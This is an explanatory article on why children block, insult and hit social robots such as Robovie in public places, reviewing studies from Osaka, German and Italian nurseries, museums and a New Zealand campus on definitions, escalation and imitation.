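# Why children test and mistreat social robots in public, and what it shows about agency

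## What counts as a child mistreating a robot?

Children who meet a robot in a public place, with no adult beside them, sometimes block its way, call it names, or hit and kick it. The most detailed records come from a shopping mall in Osaka, Japan. In a mild case, a child might stand in front of a robot that is driving along a corridor. The robot stops and asks the child to let it through. The child moves aside, then steps back into its path when it starts forward. Nothing breaks and nobody gets hurt, but the robot cannot do its job. Observers might call this abuse, play, or an attempt to find out what the robot will do.

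### The robot, and sometimes a person behind it

A social robot is a robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture or other social signals. It might give directions, guide museum visitors or read to children in a nursery school. A robot vacuum cleaner is not a social robot, even though it shares a house with people, because it is built to clean floors.

Most of the detailed evidence on children concerns one such machine, Robovie. *Robovie*, by Ishiguro, Ono and colleagues, presented it in 2001 as an interactive humanoid, a robot with a roughly human form. *Human Group Presence, Group Characteristics, and Group Norms Affect Human-Robot Interaction* (Fraune, Šabanović and Kanda, 2019) describes it as it was in the same Osaka mall in 2016 and 2017. It has a head that turns, two moving eyes and two jointed arms, all on a wheeled base, so it can look at a person and point but cannot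 walk. It senses people with ten touch sensors, two microphones and an all-round camera, and detects obstacles with two laser rangefinders. An unsigned blog post, *Interactive Humanoid Robot “Robovie”* (2010), gives its height as 120 cm and its weight as 40 kg, which makes it about as tall as a seven-year-old but much heavier.

Robovie can run entirely on its own, but the mall where Fraune and colleagues used it was too loud for it to make out speech. A researcher typed in the place each visitor wanted to reach, and the robot then looked, pointed and gave directions automatically. Researchers call this remote operation, or the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a hidden person controls some or all of what the robot does while it seems to act by itself. In a preschool study, *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning*, an operator chose a furry robot's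 replies from a limited set of lines, so it appeared autonomous without having to understand what the children said.

Remote operation matters for any claim that children are testing how a robot responds. A contingent response is one that depends on what the other party has just done, and a human operator notices far more of what a child does than Robovie's sensors do. Riek reviewed 54 remote-operation experiments published between 2001 and 2011. About 91% of them limited what the operator could make the robot do, but only 11% limited what the operator could recognise. In most of these experiments, then, the robot had a limited set of behaviours, but the operator chose among them with a human's full understanding of the situation. A child who tries something new on such a robot may get a well-timed answer that its sensors could not have triggered.

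An autonomous robot may not detect everything a child does to it. For *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) let 23 children aged seven to nine interact freely, one at a time, with a Robovie patrolling a laboratory room in Japan. The software treated only a person standing in front of the robot as an obstacle, so the robot did not react when many of the children walked close behind it or alongside it. If the children were testing the robot, they learned that this had no effect, whereas a hidden operator would probably have seen them and pressed a button to make it respond.

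Knowing about the operator can also affect how people judge a robot. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* describes an experiment in which participants who had heard that a person was controlling the robot found it more human-like than an autonomous one, possibly because they were judging the person. Hiding the operator avoids this only as long as the child does not suspect that somebody is there.

### Two definitions from 2015

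Two papers from the same 2015 conference defined "robot abuse" for the Osaka studies. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, by Dražen Brščić and colleagues, counted both persistent offensive action, spoken or unspoken, and physical violence as abuse when they went against the robot's role or its human-like or animal-like nature. *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?*, by Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues, used a similar definition, which Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* reprints. It defined abuse as words or acts that a child repeats frequently and that can be interpreted as an offence against the robot's role or the human-like features it presents. Takayuki Kanda co-wrote both papers, so the two definitions are hardly independent.

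Whether an act counts as mistreatment depends on the robot's role and its likeness to a person. A child who stands in front of a robot on patrol can keep it from its task, but if the same robot is parked and switched off, the child isn't interfering with anything. Likeness matters for physical acts. Nomura's team listed bending the joints of the robot's arms and head among the serious forms of abuse, along with kicking and punching. A desk lamp's joint is made to be bent, but bending a joint on a body with a face and shoulders looks like twisting somebody's arm.

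Neither definition requires the robot to be damaged, to suffer, or even to be able to suffer. Blocking Robovie for ten minutes is abuse in this sense even if the child leaves no scratch, while tripping and accidentally knocking it over is not, even if it breaks. Whether the children think the robot can suffer is a separate question, which Nomura and his colleagues asked them.

The two definitions differ on whether a single kick counts as abuse. On the most natural reading of Brščić and colleagues' definition, offensive action must be persistent, but one act of violence is enough. Nomura and colleagues require frequent repetition for every behaviour, so their definition, read literally, excludes a child who kicks once and runs off. The two papers also seem to treat obstruction slightly differently. Nomura and colleagues list persistent obstruction first among abusive behaviours. The abstract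 by Brščić and colleagues reports that children in many cases obstructed the robot, and then that some "actually abused" it with words, kicks and punches, which seems to imply that obstruction alone is not abuse.

Other researchers have used different criteria. *How safe are service robots in urban environments?* (Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues, 2010) covers improper and violent behaviour that people intend to cause damage or impede the robot's operation. An observer with a video camera cannot see that intention. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) treats robot abuse as acts against robots that resemble aggression between people. A punch clearly fits, but blocking a robot's way is harder to classify, because people block each other to threaten, to tease, or because they haven't noticed anyone behind them.

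The 2015 definitions suit fieldwork better because a coder can apply them to what a child visibly does. But to use them, the coder must already see the robot as having a role to respect or a human likeness to offend against. A high count of abuse therefore shows how the acts look to an adult who sees the robot that way, but cannot show that the child shared that view.

### From a moment's curiosity to a kick

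The mildest act Nishiwaki and colleagues describe is stopping once in front of a moving robot, out of curiosity, to see how it reacts. This is not abuse under either 2015 definition. Persistent obstruction is the same act continued or repeated, so counting cases requires a rule about time. In their laboratory, Nishiwaki and colleagues timed each obstruction from when a child stepped in front of the robot until the child had been out of the way for more than three seconds. Under this rule, if the child in the corridor moves aside for two seconds and then steps back, the obstruction counts as one long one, but if the gap is four seconds, it counts as two. Totals from studies with different cut-offs are therefore not comparable.

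That experiment also shows how broadly the word can be used. An adult helper demonstrated standing in the robot's way, asked the child to try it, then withdrew to a corner, telling the child that it was break time and they could do as they liked. The researchers counted only what happened after the helper had sat down. Still, in their hypotheses they call the children's blocking "abusive interactions", and continuing a game that an adult has just taught differs from pestering a robot in a mall unprompted.

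Unlike kicking or blocking, an insult neither touches the robot nor stops it from working. A robot that cannot parse speech in a noisy building will not register the insult, but the other children will. Some of what children shout at a robot may be meant for their friends. The same may be true of blocking and kicking, but those acts still involve the robot, while shouting can become an exchange between the children alone.

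Physical violence covers kicking, punching and shoving a robot, and bending its joints. It is the form of mistreatment most likely to break the robot, and Nishiwaki and colleagues point out that a hard push can also topple the robot and hurt somebody. A child who kicks a robot does not necessarily have a worse motive than one who blocks it, or even a different motive.

### Abuse, bullying, testing

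Nishiwaki and colleagues note that researchers use "robot abuse", "robot bullying" and "robot mistreatment" for the same phenomenon. In ordinary English these words differ in meaning, and each of the popular terms implies a motive.

"Abuse" suggests a wrong done to someone, because its most familiar uses concern children, partners and animals. The 2015 definitions leave out that meaning, but readers who see the word in a headline will still tend to assume it.

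"Bullying" assumes more, because psychologists generally define it as aggression that aims to hurt a victim, which makes sense only if the bully thinks the victim can be hurt or humiliated. A child who bullied Robovie in this sense would have to think it had some kind of mind. Salvini and colleagues chose the word partly because the young people they watched seemed to want a social, if hostile, encounter with the robot and did not behave like vandals. But they define bullying by an intention to damage or impede the robot, and a person can intend that without wanting to hurt its feelings.

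"Boundary-testing", by contrast, implies that the child has a respectable motive, that of finding something out. But the term doesn't distinguish between a child who wants to see what the robot will do when someone blocks it and one who wants to see how much they can get away with before an adult steps in. The robot hardly matters in the second case, since a fountain or an escalator might do just as well. Anyone who calls the behaviour testing at the outset assumes what the evidence has to establish. The narrower word "probe", for an act done to find out whether and how something responds, has the same problem when applied to a child whose reasons nobody has checked.

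"Mistreatment" is not perfectly neutral either, since it implies that there is a proper way to treat a robot, but it leaves the child's motive open. From here on, it covers blocking, insulting and physically attacking a robot, and "robot abuse" refers only to the category that a particular team of researchers coded.

### Two senses of agency

"Agency" has two meanings in this subject, one about the child and one about the robot, and the later sections ask about both.

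*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, a 2026 paper, gives the current definition of that sense as the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. Its example is a person who flips a light switch, sees the room brighten, and feels that they made this happen. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* explains that the same experience lets people distinguish events they caused from those that happened by chance or were caused by someone else. A child who steps in front of a robot and hears it ask for room has caused its response in the same way, and can do it again at once to make sure.

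Perceived agency is the degree to which a person treats the robot as acting on its own aims. Takayama (2011), in *Perspectives on agency*, sets aside whether a machine really has agency, because people act on what they perceive. Under a sharper definition by J. Gregory Trafton and colleagues, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024), people perceive agency in something when its actions seem to come mainly from its own thoughts and feelings and less from its surroundings. Their questionnaire items cover, for instance, whether the thing acts with purpose, has goals, and wanted to do what it did.

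People can feel a strong sense of agency when they use an object without seeing the object itself as an agent. A light switch gives its user this feeling, but nobody thinks the switch wants anything. If a robot makes the same request every time a child blocks it, its behaviour may likewise seem to come from the child rather than from any aim of its own, and more so the more reliably the child can set it off. Yet responsiveness can also make an object look like an agent. Takayama recounts experiments by the psychologist Susan Johnson with a fuzzy blob about the size of a beach ball, which could move, beep and flash lights. People followed the blob's "gaze" as if it were looking at something, but only when its behaviour had depended on what another person did; movement alone was not enough. It is therefore hard to predict whether a child will see a robot that answers every provocation as an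 agent or as a gadget.

How a child regards a robot may also depend on when the question is asked. Takayama separates what people perceive in the moment from what they believe on reflection. Adults in the blob experiments followed the blob's gaze even though they denied that it was a true agent. She suggests that a programmer who helped write the code for a beer-delivering robot could still feel that it was an agent as it handed him the bottle. Studies of children usually capture only one of these responses. Video of a child blocking Robovie records behaviour in the moment, while an interview afterwards records what the child believes on reflection, and a child who tells the interviewer that the robot is only a machine may have treated it as somebody a few minutes earlier.

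## How does blocking a robot turn into hitting it?

Serious robot abuse gets worse little by little, as bullying between people does, rather than starting suddenly, according to Yamada's 2022 talk *ロボットいじめのエスカレートモデル* ("An escalation model of robot bullying"). Takayuki Kanda's group had built a statistical model in 2015 so that a robot could predict abuse and avoid it. To study how a single child gets from one act to the next, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, followed children in the Osaka mall from when they met a robot until they left it. They had presented an earlier version of this work at a conference in 2020.

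### Nine children who went all the way

For the first part of the study, the team used the Trajectory Equifinality Model (TEM), a method that Tatsuya Sato, Jaan Valsiner and other psychologists set out in 2006. Equifinality is a term from systems theory for reaching the same end state by different routes. A researcher using TEM chooses an end state, finds people who all reached it, and puts each person's history on a timeline. The researcher marks events that appear in every history as points that everyone has to pass. Where the paths fork, the researcher looks for what pushed each person one way or the other. In TEM, pressure towards the end state is called social guidance and pressure away from it social direction.

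Yamada and colleagues took serious abuse, such as kicking and punching, as the end state. They chose nine children who had reached it and traced each encounter from the first meeting to the child's departure. Users of TEM have a rule of thumb that one case gives depth, about four show how varied the routes are, and about nine are enough to sort the routes into types. Nine is therefore an ordinary number for this method, but it is far too small to show how common any route is.

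Because the nine children were chosen by how they ended up, their histories don't show how many other children blocked the robot for a minute, got bored and went to find their parents. An event that all nine share isn't necessarily a cause, because it may have been just as common among the children who stopped early.

### Four stages

From these histories the team drew a path with four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse.

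Most of the reasons a child approaches a robot are probably harmless. *子供たちの引き起こす「ロボットいじめ行動」の回避*, a Japanese paper on how a robot might escape bullying, describes children who began to interact with a robot out of interest and then sometimes went too far. Its observers recorded 117 persistent attacks among children who had shown an interest in the robot.

At the mild stage, the child does not yet use force. This stage includes persistent blocking, and name-calling fits most naturally here too. At the physical stage, the child starts to use force on the robot, and at the severe stage the force becomes more serious. The last two stages differ in degree, so whether a slap counts as physical or severe depends on the coder's rule, as with the timing of obstructions.

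The stages describe an order, but a child who blocks a robot will not necessarily go on to kick it.

### Five things other people do

In this model, a social guide is an event that accompanies a child's move to the next stage. The team found five and checked them against two larger sets of recordings.

| Social guide | What the child does | Recordings used for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Other children are present | Approaches the robot | 12 hours, 522 children |
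| Another child mildly abuses the robot | Starts mild abuse | 12 hours, 522 children |
| Another child physically abuses the robot | Starts physical abuse | 12 hours, 522 children |
| Another child joins in | Moves to severe abuse | 40 hours, 363 children |
| Others encourage the child | Moves to severe abuse | 40 hours, 363 children |

An invented case illustrates the difference between them. An eight-year-old boy comes out of a shop and sees three children around a robot. He might have walked past if no one else had been there, but the small crowd suggests there is something worth seeing, so he goes over. One of the three keeps stepping into the robot's path, and the boy takes a turn. Then a girl slaps the robot on the arm. The boy, who until now has only stood in its way, slaps it too.

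If a friend holds the robot's arm while the boy hits it, the two are acting jointly rather than just taking turns, and the boy can do things he could not manage alone. Business Insider's *Japanese researchers watch as a gang of children beats up their robot* describes a real example from the Osaka mall, in which children formed a ring around the robot. This took several children because each could block only one side. But these children were jointly blocking the robot, and the escalation model links joint action with the later step from physical to severe abuse.

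Encouragement might be a friend shouting "harder!" or laughing at each blow. The person encouraging the boy need not touch the robot. Yamada and colleagues describe this guide as encouragement "from others", whereas they describe joint action as involving another child, so an amused adult might also count as encouraging him.

Each of the five guides is either something people do or their mere presence, and none is a reaction by the robot. This limits how much the model can help explain testing. A boy may hit harder because his friend is laughing, because the robot's polite request has become dull, or both, and the guides cover only the friend's influence.

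### Checking the guides on more children

The nine histories had no comparison group, but the larger samples did. To test the guides to approaching, mild abuse and physical abuse, the team coded the behaviour of all 522 children who visited the observed area during 12 hours of recordings, then tested whether children were more likely to enter a stage when its guide was present.

Only a child who is already using force can move on to severe abuse, so the team needed more data to study the remaining two guides. In 40 hours of recordings, it found 363 children who physically abused the robot, or about nine an hour. The team compared these children with one another to see whether those who went further were more likely to have somebody joining in or encouraging them.

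The study found all five associations, but the article's abstract gives no effect sizes. With samples this large, a fairly modest difference can be statistically significant and still leave most of the behaviour unexplained. For example, suppose that half of the 522 children had seen another child mildly abuse the robot, and that about half of all the children went on to mild abuse themselves. A gap of roughly nine percentage points between those who had seen it and those who had not would then be significant at the usual 5% level.

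That calculation also treats the children as 522 separate cases, but children tend to visit malls in twos and threes. If three brothers always do the same thing, we learn little more from watching all three than from watching one. A test that ignores this will make the result look more certain than it is.

### Did the children copy each other?

Yamada and colleagues set out to test whether each guide "promoted" its stage, but they report their findings as correlations. They are right to make this weaker claim, because copying is only one possible reason a child might kick a robot soon after another child has.

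Children can copy violence they see, as Albert Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross showed at Stanford in 1961. Their experiment involved 72 nursery-school children, who averaged a little over four years old. Twenty-four of them each watched an adult attack a Bobo doll, an inflatable figure with a weighted base that rocks upright after a blow. The adult punched it, hit it with a mallet and kicked it around the room. Another 24 children saw an adult play quietly, and the last 24 had no adult to watch. The experimenters then annoyed every child by taking away some attractive toys, and observed the child in a room with a smaller Bobo doll. Children who had seen the attack repeated many of the adult's acts and some of the adult's phrases. About 70% of the other children showed none of this behaviour.

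The experimenters decided which children saw the attack, so the result cannot be explained by aggressive children seeking each other out. Four years later, David Hicks found that children also copied filmed attacks by other children, which is closer to the situation in the mall.

In a second experiment, also from 1965, Bandura showed 66 children a film of an adult attacking the doll, with different endings. Children who saw the adult punished copied less than children who saw the adult rewarded or saw no consequence. When Bandura then offered treats for showing what the adult had done, the difference disappeared. All the children had learned the acts, but some had held back from doing them. Children who see another child kick a robot without consequence are in much the same position as those whose film ended without a punishment.

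Still, the doll is a toy made for punching and, unlike the robot, does not ask people to let it through. In the 1961 experiment, the adult also left before the children hit the doll, so they were not trying to impress the person they copied. In a mall, the friend who kicked first is usually still there, so a child who kicks next may be following an example, showing off, or trying not to look timid. Nishiwaki and colleagues list peer pressure, along with curiosity and enjoyment, among the reasons children most often gave for abusing robots.

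Shared opportunity could produce the same correlations without any copying. When the last adult leaves the area, all the children there are freer to act at once. If the robot has driven into a corner, it is an easier target for all of them. Two children might each have hit it even if the other had not been there, but a coder would record one child's physical abuse followed by another's.

Children who arrive together may also treat the robot the same way because they were already similar. Friends choose each other partly because they enjoy the same things, and brothers and sisters grow up under the same rules, so both children may be rough with the robot, or both may leave it alone, without either influencing the other. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski called the general difficulty the reflection problem. When the members of a group behave alike, an observer cannot tell from their behaviour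 alone whether they influence each other or are merely similar. Knowing which child kicked first helps only a little, because it rules out the second kick as the cause of the first but does not rule out a common cause of both.

There is some evidence that likeness does not explain everything. When Fraune and colleagues put a stationary Robovie in the Osaka mall to give directions, people whose own characteristics made them unlikely to interact with it were more likely to do so if others in their group did. This supports the idea that companions draw people towards a robot, which is close to what the first social guide describes. But the researchers could not have recorded everything that friends have in common, and the visitors were mostly asking the way, so the study is only weak evidence about kicking.

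A stronger test would separate children who came together from children who had never met. Strangers have not chosen each other's company, so if children kicked more when a stranger kicked, similarity between them would be a weaker explanation, though they may still have had the same opportunity to kick. Researchers could improve the test further by choosing at random which children see somebody block a robot, as Bandura's team did with the doll. Nishiwaki and colleagues demonstrated blocking in their experiment only to get the behaviour started, not to test its effect in this way.

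Imitation is probably part of the reason children go from blocking a robot to hitting it, since they readily copy aggression in experiments and have many chances to do so in the mall. It cannot be the whole reason, because the first child to block a robot has nobody to copy.

### A bully, a helper and an audience?

Research on school bullying similarly shifted from studying the bully alone to studying the whole group. In *我が国のいじめの態様に関する論評*, a review of forms of bullying in Japan, Makoto Suda writes that the problem cannot be considered without the "four-layer structure" that the sociologist Yohji Morita and a colleague described in the 1980s. The layers are the victim, the bullies, an audience that enjoys the bullying, and bystanders who act as if they had not seen it.

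Christina Salmivalli and her colleagues measured how common such roles were in Finland in 1996. They asked 573 pupils aged 12 and 13 how their classmates behaved when somebody was being bullied. They classed about 8% of the pupils as bullies, who take the lead, and 7% as assistants, who join in. Another 20% were reinforcers, who laugh or cheer, 24% were outsiders, who keep away, and 17% were defenders, who take the victim's side. Most of the rest were victims or had no clear role.

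Several of these roles have counterparts among the children around the robot. A child who joins in resembles an assistant, and one who shouts encouragement resembles a reinforcer. Children who stand nearby look like onlookers, although in the escalation model their presence is also associated with another child's decision to approach. The comparison is useful because it draws attention to children who never touch the robot. If encouragement does lead to more abuse, a child who only laughs may contribute as much to the next kick as a child who kicks the robot.

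The comparison with bullying fails because the robot's situation differs from that of a bullied child. Bullying is meant to hurt, and it is usually repeated over time against someone who finds it hard to defend themselves. Robovie cannot easily defend itself, but it and the child are strangers, and their encounter may be over in minutes. A bullied pupil has to return to the same classroom the next morning, knows who laughed, and may come to dread going back. A robot that meets a new set of children every afternoon has no obvious equivalent of this experience.

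The roles also differ in how long they last. The Finnish pupils had watched each other over a long period and were reporting how a classmate usually behaved. In the invented case, the boy beside the robot goes from onlooker to assistant in a couple of minutes and might be leading by the end, so it would make little sense to call him "a reinforcer" because of one laugh. The children around the robot are also not a settled group of classmates from which a defender might come forward. The five guides include nobody who tells the others to stop, but the model covers what drives escalation, so this does not show that such children never appear.

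The comparison works better for the children's relationships with each other. Brothers, classmates and friends go home together, and one of them may gain or lose standing by what he dared to do to the robot. Those relationships can last for years, even if the robot plays only a minor part in them.

### Stopping the first child

According to Nishiwaki and colleagues, Yamada's team concluded that abuse becomes very difficult to stop once it has escalated and many children are taking part, so the aim should be to prevent the first abusive act, by a single child. Nishiwaki's team designed their anger experiment around that first act.

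How much this would achieve depends on whether the correlations reflect children influencing one another. Suppose each child who abuses the robot leads, on average, half a child more to do the same. The first act then results in a total of two abusive children (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and preventing it prevents the abuse by both. If each child leads 0.8 of another, the total is five. But if the children act alike only because they are similar, or because no adult is watching, stopping the first child prevents only that child's abuse, since the others would have started anyway.

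Even then, there is a case for acting early. When one child is standing in the robot's way, nobody has hit it yet, and the situation is easier to handle than a ring of children cheering each other on. But the moment is hard to recognise, because a child who is about to make a game of blocking the robot and a child who has stopped for a look do the same thing for the first few seconds. A robot that reacts sharply to both will scold many children who were about to walk away.

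## Does the same thing happen with other robots and in other places?

The escalation model is based on recordings of one robot in one mall. People elsewhere had been blocking robots on purpose long before those recordings, although the early reports come from engineers who were working on other problems.

### Museum guides and a public demonstration

In May 1997 engineers ran RHINO, a wheeled tour-guide robot, in the Deutsches Museum Bonn. Over six days it guided more than 2,000 visitors, and at times over a hundred people surrounded it. Burgard, Cremers and colleagues (1999) write in *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* that visitors often tried to "challenge" the robot. Some kept standing in its way to drive it out of the exhibition area, towards parts of the museum with hazards, including a staircase, that were not on its map and that it could not sense.

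A child who blocks Robovie only delays it, but these visitors were herding RHINO, which moved at up to 80 cm a second, towards places where it might wreck itself. The article is about RHINO's software, though, and mentions the blocking to explain why the robot's safety could not depend on cooperative visitors. It gives no count of the incidents and no ages for the visitors, so "often" is the engineers' impression, and the visitors may well have been adults.

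Most people who block a tour-guide robot are not trying to obstruct it. Nieuwenhuisen, Gaspers and colleagues (2010), who ran a later robot called Robotinho in the same museum, note that visitors usually end up in its path because they are listening to it. Minerva, a robot guide at the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History, honked its horn when someone blocked its way, according to the engineering magazine Illumin. Some of those people were presumably listening too.

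In an early report that singles out children, Mark Scheeff and his colleagues described in 2000 how the public responded to Sparky, a small remotely operated robot with an expressive face. They noticed in passing that some boys treated it aggressively, but they did not measure this.

In the South Korean demonstration that led Salvini's team to write about "bullying", researchers did at least watch people's behaviour directly, to learn whether they would accept robots in public. The result Salvini and colleagues found most interesting was that young people reacted with extreme curiosity and, "quite often", aggression. They call the results preliminary, and "quite often" could mean one young person in three or one in twenty.

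These reports come from separate teams working with different robots in Germany, the United States and South Korea, so the behaviour is not unique to Osaka or to Robovie. They give very little indication of how common it is, because engineers will remember the people who sent a robot towards a staircase but have no reason to count the people who walked past.

### Children who see the robot every week

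A child in a mall may never meet the robot again, but children in a nursery or daycare centre meet it repeatedly, with adults they know in the room.

Jan Ole Rixen worked one day a week for a year as a caregiver at a daycare centre in southern Germany, which takes about 45 children aged one to six, some of them disabled. After eight months without a robot, he brought a NAO, a humanoid 58 cm tall, on fourteen Mondays between February and July 2025. When a child held up a picture card, the robot spoke a matching phrase, such as "I want to go to the garden". This was partly meant to give a voice to children who could not speak.

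Rixen, Gerling and Bruno (2026) report in *Long-Term Integration of a Robot in an Inclusive Daycare* that the children mostly held up cards at random to hear the robot talk. The more active and outgoing ones also forced its limbs and knocked it down, which the researchers describe as testing its physical limits. When the robot kept looking at somebody else, one child standing directly in front of it turned its head by force, against the motors, until it faced the child. Nomura lists bending a head joint as serious abuse, but this child seems to have wanted the robot's attention.

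The same children could be tender with the robot. One toddler kept trying to hug it, but it often fell over, and the upset child would then try to set it upright. A caregiver who found the NAO on the floor could not have known whether somebody had shoved it or hugged it. Another toddler put a plush octopus on its head and put it back whenever it slipped off. Some children sat beside the robot and told it about their lives.

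In the first two sessions, the children mainly learned to use the cards and watched how the robot reacted. During the next ten or so, as they used it less, excited children repeatedly pushed it over, and it had to sit during later sessions to protect the hardware. This suggests that novelty was not the main cause of rough handling, which should otherwise have been worst at the beginning. Familiarity did not make the robot safe, at least not within a few weeks. It is impossible to tell whether the children became gentler after that, because a seated robot is harder to topple and by the last two sessions each child interacted with it only a few times. Rixen also wrote his notes during breaks and after leaving, and he did not count incidents.

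The caregivers most clearly influenced when children could reach the robot. At first they carried it to another room before meals, because one child making it talk would set off the rest. Later they had it wish everyone a tasty lunch. None of this stopped the shoving during free play. The researchers add that children at the centre regularly treated toys and other objects roughly, so a child who knocks over a NAO may be treating it the same way they treat a tower of blocks.

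Some testing had little to do with the robot. A preschooler who had been refused a trip to the gymnasium held up the gymnasium card and then argued that the robot wanted to go there too, using the robot to challenge the caregiver's rule.

Results were similarly mixed with younger children in Italy. For *Playing with robots in a nursery* (2025), Rossini, Manzi and colleagues filmed 25 children aged 18 to 36 months at two nurseries near Milan in 2021. They used two robots small enough for a toddler to carry: Idol, which looks like an astronaut and talks, and Pixy, a more mechanical one on tracks. In several half-hour meetings, a researcher first showed the children how the robots worked. The team then put the robots among the ordinary toys for sixteen half-hour sessions, with a teacher and the researcher present.

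One boy ran round the room shaking Idol, and later stroked its head. Another child dropped it, held it by the neck to look at its face, and then kissed it. Others fed it with a spoon or put it to bed under a blanket. The researchers sorted the play into categories such as exploration, imitation and pretend play, but had none for mistreatment, so the absence of abuse from their results reflects their categories as much as the children's behaviour. A coder in the Osaka study might have marked the shaking as violence, though in a two-year-old it is hard to tell violence from exploration.

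Familiarity with the robots did seem to reduce quarrels between the children in Milan. They argued over whose turn it was, and one pushed another to keep Idol. Play became calmer in later sessions, which the researchers put down partly to the children getting used to the robots. This is not evidence that the children became gentler with the robots.

Rixen and colleagues review two older projects with similar findings. Hideki Kozima's team took Keepon, a small remotely operated robot, to a preschool and to a centre for children with developmental disorders, where the children could play with it or ignore it. The team saw violence, but also saw children protect the robot and try to teach it things. Fumihide Tanaka's team found that toddlers came to treat a robot more as a peer than as a toy. But the staff had told the children to be careful with it, contrary to the researchers' instructions,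 so the children may have been gentle partly because they were told to be.

### Adults do it too

Benjamin Lebrun and his colleagues in New Zealand wanted to know whether people distrust an offer that seems too generous; they did not set out to study mistreatment. They stood a NAO robot on a table at the University of Canterbury, where a hidden operator had it offer passers-by a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it. In other sessions, a man in his twenties made the same offers. The passers-by did not know they were in a study. Those in the final sample were at least 18, and nearly all were students.

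Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) report in *Too good to be true* that 21 people stole cookies from the robot and nine touched it uninvited, while nobody stole from the man or touched him. Eight of the nine who touched the robot pressed its power button repeatedly. When the robot objected, two people quickly walked away, but most of the others were amused and carried on, sometimes until an experimenter stepped in.

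At most 30 of the roughly 530 people who noticed the robot, or about 6%, misbehaved. The total includes 388 who ignored it and 116 who accepted or refused its offer and stayed in the analysis. The man made his offer to about 125 people, counting those who ignored him. At the same rate, about seven of them would have misbehaved, so luck is unlikely to explain why none did. But unlike the small robot on a table, he could have grabbed hold of the cookie box, so the difference may show only that people steal from those who cannot stop them.

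Observers guessed that 18 of the 21 thieves were male, although the people who answered the robot's offer were almost evenly split between men and women. The male majority among the thieves fits what Scheeff's team noticed about boys, but it could also reflect who happened to be passing, since nobody recorded the sex of the hundreds who ignored the robot.

Insults are not confined to children either. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes a talking robot head with a female-sounding voice that spent three days in a large British church. It answered questions about the building in several languages, and the researchers had programmed it to end the conversation if someone kept going off topic. When it did this to one group of visitors, one of them called it a whore. The paper does not give the speaker's age, but many adults, as well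 as children, touched the robot's face. The researchers intervened only once, when somebody tried to roll its head. They took field notes but recorded no video, so they give no rates.

Even the people in charge of the German NAO enjoyed making it fail. One caregiver discovered that it mispronounced repeated letters, and several times typed strings such as "AAA BBB CCC" to hear the mistakes. An observer might have described the same behavior in a child as testing the robot's limits.

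Children are not the only people who mistreat robots. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* describes mistreatment ranging from verbal harassment to deliberate destruction, often unprovoked, and does not link it to any age group. Physical force may be more typical of children. If the area was about equally busy in Yamada's two sets of Osaka recordings, about a fifth of the children who entered it used force on the robot (nine an hour out of about 44). On the New Zealand campus, fewer than 2% of people touched the robot uninvited, and neither report on adults mentions a kick or a punch.

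That gap is large, but age is only one possible explanation. A student on the way to a lecture has less time than a child waiting for a parent to finish shopping, and may worry more about who is watching. The two teams were also looking for different things. It would be fairer to count what adults and children do to the same robot in the same corridor, and to include the adults who stand by and laugh.

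### Too many differences at once

The studies differ from each other in so many ways that a contrast between any two of them is hard to explain.

| Place and study | People | Robot | Adults in charge | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka mall, Yamada and colleagues | Children | Drives about | Often none nearby | Video, with counts |
| Bonn museum, Burgard and colleagues | Visitors, ages not given | Drives about | Not stated | Engineers' impressions |
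| Milan nurseries, Rossini and colleagues | Aged 18–36 months | Two small robots that children carry | Teacher and researcher | Video, no counts of rough handling |
| German daycare, Rixen and colleagues | Aged one to six | Stands, later sits | Caregivers | Field notes |
| New Zealand campus, Lebrun and colleagues | Mostly students | Stands on a table | Hidden operator and helpers | Counts of theft and touching |
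| British church, Blair and colleagues | Visitors of all ages | Head that stays in one place | Researcher walking around | Field notes |

What people can do to a robot depends largely on its body. People can't block the way of a robot that stays in place, so blocking, which children in Osaka often did, could hardly occur in the daycare centre or the church. A two-year-old can shake Idol but could not lift Robovie. A study may therefore report no blocking or no shaking because the act wasn't possible, which is the first thing to check.

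Supervision probably matters, but it wasn't the only difference between the settings. The nursery children were younger than many of those in the mall, their robot was smaller and familiar to them, and a teacher was in the room. Any of these could account for the kissing and the spoon-feeding. The robot and the kind of place also differed from country to country, so these studies don't show that German children are gentler with robots than Japanese ones.

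Researchers have paid more attention to group size, with mixed results. When Fraune and colleagues watched 2,714 people in the Osaka mall, groups interacted with the direction-giving Robovie more often, for longer and more positively than people on their own. But they also cite a 2015 finding that groups of unaccompanied children were more aggressive towards robots than single children were, and other work in which children learning with a robot were no more negative in groups. Their explanation is that people pursue a shared aim more strongly in a group than they would alone, whether that aim is to get directions or to annoy the robot.

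The aim can also spread between children who have never met. *Serious Play to Encourage Socialization between Unfamiliar Children* (2025) covers 212 play sessions outside the laboratory with a simple LEGO robot for preschoolers. Children who did not know each other started playing together by copying one another, just as friends did. Although this was ordinary play, the finding makes it more plausible that a child in a mall would copy a stranger who is blocking a robot.

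Two of the studies held something constant. Rossini's team gave the same children two different robots and found more pretend play and imitation with the human-like one. Lebrun's team had a robot and a man make the same offer. None of the studies in the table compared supervised with unsupervised hours, and none counted how often the same children hit a robot from their first meeting with it to their twentieth. Researchers could make the first comparison fairly cheaply in a mall by putting an attendant within sight of the robot during randomly chosen hours and counting acts of mistreatment per child.

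Researchers would need to count separately how often children mistreat walking humanoids. The NAO has legs, but in Germany it spent much of its time sitting in a corner, and in New Zealand it was on a table the whole time. Children could block a robot that walks through a crowd, as visitors did with RHINO, and could also push it over.

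## Are the children testing what the robot will do?

Adults who watch someone handle a robot roughly sometimes call this testing, as Rixen and colleagues did at the German daycare centre. They mean that the person blocks or hits the robot to find out what happens, but a video of a kick doesn't show whether that was the reason for it.

### What would make it a test

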